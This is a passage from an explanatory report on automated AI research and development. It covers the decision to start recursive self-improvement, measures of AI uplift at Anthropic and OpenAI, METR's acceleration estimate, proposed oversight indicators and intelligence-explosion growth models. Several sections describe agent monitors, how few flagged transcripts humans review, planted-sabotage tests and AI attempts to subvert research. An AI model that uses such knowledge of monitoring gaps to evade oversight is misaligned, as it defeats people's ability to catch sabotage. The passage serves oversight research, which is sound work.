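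Gradual change is a problem in all three places, because the company decides which changes are large enough to report. If an internal model gets 1 percent better at a task every day, no single update looks important, but after 60 days it is about 82 percent better. A quarterly summary might record the total improvement, but only long after the model had started using its new abilities.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take.

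### Whether to begin at all

Reporting rules are based on the assumption that development will go ahead. In July 2026, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* helped popularise "pacing" as a word for slowing it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 that people must always keep control of AI systems.

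It is harder to say when AI-only development would be acceptable. At an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions. One person withdrew because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others produced a long one, ranging from better cybersecurity to assurance that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI, some AI that runs factories and robots, and others AI whose reasoning people couldn't follow at all.

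He then models the decision as a game between two parties, which could be companies or countries. A party that begins recursive self-improvement gains a benefit of 1, and each program causes expected damage *r* to both parties. The table shows what one party receives in each case.

| Assumption | Both begin | It begins alone | Only the other begins | Neither begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
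| *r* = 3/4, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, a second program adds no risk | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the risks add together, beginning changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does. Each party therefore gains by beginning if *r* is below 1. If *r* is below 1/2, both parties are better off when both begin than when neither does. If *r* is between 1/2 and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by beginning but both would prefer that neither did. If *r* is above 1, even a party that cares only about itself does better not to begin.

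The last row of the table covers the case in which recursive self-improvement is either disastrous or safe, no matter who starts it or how many do. If the other party has already begun, holding back gives up the benefit without preventing a disaster. If the other party is holding back, it is better to do the same. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if one lights candles anyway, the other has little reason not to. He suspects that AI companies could end up in the bad outcome out of habit, because pushing ahead was less dangerous with earlier systems.

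Conitzer expects the truth to be somewhere between these assumptions about risk. If *r* is 3/2, his payoffs still give a party a reason to follow the other as long as a second program adds less than two-thirds of the first one's risk. The parties may also disagree about *r*. If one puts it at 1/4 and the other at 3/2, and a second program adds no risk, the first party starts and the second then has a reason to follow, so one confident company could be enough to start the race. Conitzer stresses that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to put a value on *r*, so the model can't show which of these situations is real.

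One argument against slowing AI development is that delay would postpone its benefits. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It also objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. Delay may matter less where something other than research limits progress. For example, Conitzer quotes Anthropic's observation that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

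A country that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead, partly through tighter chip controls, to gain time and leverage for managing the risks of automated research. This only works if the leading country eventually uses some of that time for safety. Its rivals may also see the longer lead as a reason to hurry.

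An agreement to hold back would also require each side to know whether the other had begun, which is hard when the work happens inside companies. The institute recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. This monitoring might reveal a large training run, but probably not whether a person or an AI system had decided to start it.

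## Measuring how much is automated and how much faster work goes

Any rule that depends on the speed of AI development needs a way to measure it. Anthropic's figures from 2026 measure different things, so they could all be right even though they differ. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, which is a share of tasks. Its researchers estimated that AI let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without it, a measure called uplift. Its models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. This is the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power and on whether the extra work proves useful.

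### From faster tasks to faster progress

Amdahl's law, which explained why a faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training, also applies to a researcher's working day. If a share *p* of her time goes to tasks that AI makes *s* times faster, her total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose an AI researcher spends 30 percent of her time coding, and coding becomes 10 times faster. In a ten-hour day, three hours of coding shrink to 18 minutes, but the other seven hours stay the same. She now needs 7.3 hours for what used to take ten, so her output rises to about 1.37 times its previous level. Even instant coding would raise it to only about 1.43 times, because the other seven hours would remain. If 80 percent of all her work became 10 times faster, the same day's work would take 2.8 hours, and her output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level.

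The formula can also be used in reverse to check large claims. Someone who produces 4 times as much in the same hours must have saved at least three-quarters of the time her old work took. To produce 12 times as much, she must have handed nearly 92 percent of that work to AI and spent almost no time instructing the agents or reading what they produce.

The share of tasks that AI speeds up can differ from the share of working time those tasks take. If AI makes 80 percent of the tasks on a to-do list 10 times faster, but those tasks took only a fifth of the day, output rises by about 22 percent.

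Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either. Suppose a new training method takes ten weeks to develop, five for people's work and five for training runs that nobody can shorten. If people work 4 times as fast, the project takes 6.25 weeks, which is 1.6 times as fast as before. If they work 12 times as fast, it takes about 5.4 weeks, or about 1.85 times as fast as before, so tripling the speed of people's work from 4 to 12 times raises the project's pace by only about 15 percent.

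Real projects are less rigid than this. Agents can run several trials at once, and a good idea can make half the training runs unnecessary. AI also creates work, such as checking its output. Anthropic reports that its employees now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so some of the extra output probably contributes little to the next model.

### What it means for Claude to lead 26 percent

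The share of tasks comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

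An engineer chooses a problem, such as a test that runs slowly, and asks Claude to find the cause. If she returns to a working fix, the task is AL4. If she has to tell Claude which measurement to take next and which file to change, the task is closer to AL3.

Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 model-development tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

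By August, Claude led 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so AI collaborated on at least 64 percent without leading it. Anthropic found no measured area at AL5. By the four questions about who controls development, practically all of this work is human-AI development, because people have handed much of the execution to AI but still supervise it.

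The rise to 26 percent may exaggerate the change in how people work, because the share of tasks above a threshold can jump when many tasks start just below it. If a quarter of the tasks in February needed one more reminder than AL4 allows, a modestly better model could move them all to AL4 by August, even though they would be only a little more automated than before.

Like Anthropic's other Claude judges, the rater could also be too generous, and a work record may omit a correction that someone made in conversation. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method across companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. To check the scores, people who did the tasks could independently rate a sample, as the ZGCM team did for its own model.

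Even perfectly accurate automation ratings would not measure speed. A task at AL4 can still take as long as before if the agent works slowly or its supervisor takes two days to look at the result. The economics writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as those Claude has already taken over, but choosing problems and judging results have been harder to automate than coding.

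### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Until June, total agent time had been less than total human time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday, including agents that other agents started. The figure shows how much researchers now use agents, but very little about what they get from them. Three agents that pursue the same dead end for eight hours count as three agent-workdays, while an agent that solves the problem in ten minutes counts as about a fiftieth of one.

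Spending has the same weakness. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI per day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. At $600 a day, one researcher would use about $150,000 of AI over 250 working days. "Researcher" here includes anyone in the research organisation, such as project managers and infrastructure staff.

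Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the steep rise began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise could come from a higher price per token as well as more use.

OpenAI also claimed, by its own measurements, to have reached its goal of an automated research intern by September. Such a system must handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in. These omissions matter because, in the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Tasks of several days would probably need more interventions.

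The success rates also cover only a selected group of tasks, because an automated classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI excluded tasks whose result was uncertain. Success rates rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, which suggests that the agents became more useful, but researchers also had half a year to learn which tasks were worth delegating and how to describe them.

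OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August, the agents also produced much more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, and an agent might write 50,000 tokens of code after a decision that took 20. A small share of tokens therefore doesn't prove that AI had little influence on decisions.

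One of the more persuasive signs is that OpenAI's researchers now post less often in an internal support channel to ask colleagues for technical help. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Attendance also fell at some teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Unlike a survey, this shows people changing their behaviour, presumably because the agents answer well enough.

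Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025. Without figures that adjust for the added computing power, readers can't tell how many of the additional experiments AI made possible. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in these measures.

### Self-reports and randomised trials

Measuring uplift requires knowing how much a researcher would have produced without AI. The simplest method is to ask the researcher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The question concerned projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most of the low-priority work that people do only because AI makes it easy.

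Anthropic found the answer plausible but expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. A more sceptical critique on the forum LessWrong, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, quotes a low-confidence guess that AI had made research labour about 1.55 times faster, and offers a similar guess of its own. It also points out that employees of AI companies have often felt that the next model changed everything.

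An earlier Anthropic system card (the document published alongside a model) reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users. wunan considers these figures inflated (*wunan's shortform*). A mean that far above the median suggests a few people gave very high answers. If nine people say 2 and one says 15, the median is 2 but the mean is 3.3.

METR had already shown how wrong such estimates can be. In its trial of early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

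A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 and felt like 80. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would without AI, but they were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that correction to Anthropic's poll would reduce its figure of 4 to about 2.7. This is only an illustration, since the tools, tasks and people were all different.

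The trial used tools from early 2025, before agents could work for hours at a time, so its slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. Its lasting contribution is to show how badly developers can misjudge the effect of AI tools on their own speed. They had just finished the work and knew the code well, yet they thought the tools had made them faster.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and the results looked better for AI. Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with it and new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, or held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. This left out much of the work where AI helped most, so METR concluded that the true speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than its data showed.

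Randomised trials of how much AI speeds up work will get harder to run as agents improve. Once an agent can do a month of someone's work in a weekend, few people will agree to spend the month doing it by hand, and a company won't want to pay for the comparison. The trials can still measure AI's effect on the tasks that stay in them. Polls can cover confidential work and unreleased models, and repeating the same questions can show where staff find AI increasingly useful, but polls can't reliably measure how many times faster AI makes the work.

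In May, METR (2026) said much the same about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that work could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

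In informal Slack polls that METR reviewed in October, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model put their average productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double their answer for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain would require them to have handed nearly all of their former work to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

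### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a warning sign, regardless of how productive staff believe they are. The company checks whether the pace has doubled, whether the faster pace has lasted, and whether AI caused it. One unusually good model can look like an acceleration until the next one falls short. A larger computing budget could also double the pace without any contribution from AI. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

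Anthropic's estimates were rising, though. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its own estimate on 5 November.

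The estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Epoch AI's version uses 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and Anthropic has its own variant. METR estimated that the best score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, a score that used to rise 10 points a year would now rise 19.

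METR's overall estimate, which is a little rougher, is that the current pace on well-specified tasks is about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true value were near 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that growth in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. If the normal rate in the example were 14 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere.

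METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old rate, the same share would put AI's effect alone at 1.24 times, and if the pace has tripled, at 2.6 times. METR's evidence therefore makes a substantial effect likely but does not settle whether AI by itself has doubled the pace.

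Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this already meets Anthropic's threshold, judging from the assessment and the text of the policy. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the August risk report generally understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

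The acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. This is fairly strong evidence against waiting for AI-only development before measuring the pace.

Public data suggests steadier progress. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up in 2024 and then held steady. Its September 2026 figures show the index rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, and about 16 between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

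Part of the difference comes from which models each index includes. Several unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October, and METR could include their scores. thezvi observes that with public models alone, one can still argue that the underlying rate never changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The internal models make that argument much harder. Epoch AI's index also tracks the best public score from any company, so one company could speed up for months without affecting the index. METR's result for Anthropic can't be extended to OpenAI or Google without comparable data.

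thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, which is just compatible with the bottom of METR's range.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free model use. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access could have reached a different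 number.

### Fourteen things to measure

Repeated access by outside evaluators would help, but they also need to agree on what data to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some concern the three quantities discussed so far, and others concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets.

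| Indicator | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could take over more of the work, and whether it improves faster at safety research or at capabilities research |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Whether people still improve the result |
| Planted sabotage: the share that existing safeguards catch | Whether oversight would stop an agent that tried to subvert the research |
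| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | How much oversight the models need |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of progress in algorithms and data |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps, and whether safety teams gain less than others |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose the research agenda, the training runs and the releases |
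| Automatic records of researchers' time | Which work people have stopped doing, and how long they spend on checking |
| Defects in AI-made work, sorted by level of review | How many errors get past the reviewers |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people, and how many are left to check its work |
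| Division of compute among activities | Whether more of it goes to running AI researchers |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much autonomy the company has granted |

Time records would make the existing figures easier to interpret by showing what happens to the hours that faster coding frees. If researchers used to spend six hours a day on code and two on decisions, and now spend two on code and six on reading agents' output, AI may lead most of the coding without having saved them much time. The records would also show a shift into setting direction, which a count of merged code can't show. They require software that tracks employees all day, so Chan and colleagues warn that privacy would need careful handling.

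The compute needed to reach a fixed score is a closer measure of the pace of progress. If a model reaches the same score with half the compute needed a year ago, training has become twice as efficient. This measure excludes gains from buying more chips but includes gains from both human and AI ideas, so calling a gain automated would also require evidence of who did the work.

Other indicators are easy to collect but ambiguous. A fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced them or that the company is short of money. But if AI makes each researcher more valuable, a company may well hire more. The share of spending that goes to compute also rises when chips become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the indicators together. For example, they would worry more if both AI's role in important decisions and the number of defects in its work increased.

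Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute and about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research. In August, around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about 21,000 out of a billion. A second system checked transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, and people looked at the 50 or so with the highest priority.

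Those figures show how little of the agents' work humans read, but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed. The planted-sabotage test would help estimate that. Suppose a company gives agents 200 secret instructions to corrupt an experiment, and its monitors catch 150 of the attempts. The 50 misses would be a much stronger reason for concern than a low rate of blocked actions, which could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors work poorly. The usefulness of the result would still depend on whether the planted attempts resemble what a model would do on its own.

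Most of this information comes from voluntary company disclosures, which Toner and colleagues describe as patchy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect sensitive details, such as compute allocation and AI's role in major decisions, and perhaps publish only industry totals. In the meantime, outsiders could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that none of the proposed indicators comes with a value at which automation becomes excessive. Counts of past defects also arrive late, when the defective code may already have been used to train a new model. Some recent proposals avoid these problems by limiting development directly, for example with a cap on compute for capabilities research or a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A regulator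 could enforce such a delay without knowing whether the uplift is 2 or 12, though it would still have to find out when the company started using the model.

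## Whether the gains compound from one model to the next

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but it may not double again, because AI tools may give a company only a single lasting speed-up. The gains compound only if each model speeds up work on its successor by more than the previous model did. Development would then keep accelerating even if the company hired no one and bought no chips. Researchers call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while adding chips requires factories and data centres that take years to build.

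Improvements get harder to find over time. Farming, drug development and computer hardware have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Good's intelligence explosion would therefore happen only if research labour grew faster than the difficulty of the research.

### How one doubling affects the next

Most analyses adapt a formula that economists use for the growth of technology. Software efficiency, *A*, doubles when a company needs half as much compute for the same result. If *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant, then

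growth rate of *A* = *c* · *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *λ* describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. When *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but when it is below 1 the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

*L* still includes much human work. After full automation, it would consist of AI systems running on the company's chips. If *A* then doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *L* doubles too. The growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and it rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort, *r*.

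Suppose *β* is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Ratio of each doubling to the last | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 81 months |

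When *r* is below 1, progress slows but continues, and software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under seven years. When *r* is 1.5, any number of doublings fits within about 41 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency at that date. Almost nobody in the field takes that literally, because algorithms and chips have physical limits, and *r* must fall below 1 before software reaches them.

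### What the estimates of *r* rest on

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It uses the number of papers in each field as a measure of research effort and compares the growth in that number with existing estimates of software progress. The central values of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so at face value the loop would accelerate in all three fields.

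The 90 percent intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The last two include values at which progress would slow down. The intervals also don't account for some problems with the data. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which owe much to work in computer vision. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Computer chess has a detailed record of program strength, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that such records are the exception.

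Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort a different way, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Over the same period, language models needed roughly a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same performance. With compute weighted at two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96. The true value could be higher, because OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Reasonable choices of data therefore give values of *r* both above and below 1.

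### A tenfold pace in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) used the estimates from the three fields to work out how fast progress could become. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The lead author, Alan Chan, also led the proposal for 14 indicators of automation.

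One estimate of the size of an automated workforce starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. Models in one test used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so that capacity would equal 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

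For the loop itself, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from the three fields, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. They start from the present rate of software progress, at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. They make this projection conditional on *r* staying at this level and nothing else slowing progress.

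The result is quite sensitive to *λ*. At a value of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in most growth models extra researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio *r* is more reliable than *λ* and *β* separately, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. Software would also have to become almost 4,000 times as efficient by then, compared with about 370 times in the original calculation, without *r* falling along the way.

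Making software progress ten times as fast also doesn't mean making AI progress ten times as fast overall. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute. If compute stopped growing, software progress would have to double to maintain the overall pace, and a tenfold increase would make overall progress about five times as fast. But the 17-month calculation includes no sudden jump when millions of AI researchers start work, so it could also underestimate the pace.

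### Experiments still need chips

The formula treats research as labour alone, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how well labour can replace compute for experiments, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is above 1, a company short of compute can make up for it with more labour, for example by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. When *σ* is below 1, extra labour helps less and less until progress depends almost entirely on compute. A software explosion would then require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

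One estimate of *σ* is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought far more of it per employee. That response gives a *σ* of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

The answer changes if research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models. Suppose a company has ten times as much compute per researcher as before, but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train. Each researcher can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it allows, they estimated *σ* at about zero. More labour without more of these experiments would then add nothing.

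Neither estimate is very reliable, since there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In one check, calculating compute prices differently lowered the 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. The estimate near zero has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, following a press report on OpenAI in 2024, which makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent.

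Gains are still less likely to compound in a middle case between the two results. If labour can partly replace compute, and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises research effort by only a third of a percent. Ho and Whitfill point out that this divides every estimate of *r* by three, which puts all the central values below 1. The top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07.

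Progress could speed up a great deal before a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. In an example from Forethought, labour and compute replace each other fairly poorly (with a *σ* of about 0.83), and unlimited AI labour would raise the pace about 30-fold. That ceiling is well above the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but it drops quickly if substitution gets harder. With labour and compute weighted equally, a *σ* of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. Progress would slow again after reaching the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed the same.

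The best reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and AI could get better at predicting from them what will work at full size. More efficient training doesn't solve the problem alone, because it also lets companies train larger models, and the experiments then have to grow too. Small tests also don't always pick the right design, as the Evolved Transformer showed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. If that holds generally, the ideas needed to keep the gains compounding would be the hardest for a company with fixed compute to test.

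### Running short of data

Internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are. Model-generated data can fill the gap where a program can check it, as in much of AI research. In biology, checking it may require slow and expensive laboratory work.

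More automated research helps less if past progress came mainly from better data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most algorithmic progress did. They think a company can gain from filtering bad text out of its pretraining data only once, but that AI could help produce a growing supply of post-training data. That would relieve the shortage of data mainly for tasks whose results can be checked reliably.

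AI could rapidly get better at coding, mathematics and optimising its own training, but improve much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve AI, so it could run for some time without much effect on the rest of the economy.

### How one slow step caps the loop

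Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt", which happens when AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two necessary parts, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that part is ten times as efficient, the run takes 55 units. At a hundred times, it takes 50.5. Even if that part needed no compute, the run would still take 50. Total efficiency can therefore at most double, although the early gains look like the start of an explosion.

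One part of an AI system can also reach a limit, as a kernel does when it nears the chip's top speed. Short bursts of progress are therefore most likely in work such as kernel design, where agents get quick and reliable scores.

If AI does four-fifths of the research almost instantly, but people need as long as before for the rest, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of five. A better model then adds little, because it only speeds up the part that is already fast. Under full automation, no step has to wait for a person, so each improvement can speed up all the work. The estimates of *r* therefore assume full automation, and they don't apply to a company whose staff still choose the problems and check the results.

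Partial automation could still become a compounding loop if people's share of the work keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case. Better AI makes each unit of compute more productive in research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If the human share started at 20 percent and halved with every doubling of software efficiency, the maximum speedup would rise from 5 times to 10 and then to 20. The loop could continue even though people would always have some work left. If the share got stuck at 10 percent, perhaps because nobody could automate the choice of research problems, work would never go more than ten times as fast. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

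Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research quickly enough produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They acknowledge having little data on which tasks will be hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

### Waiting for the next model

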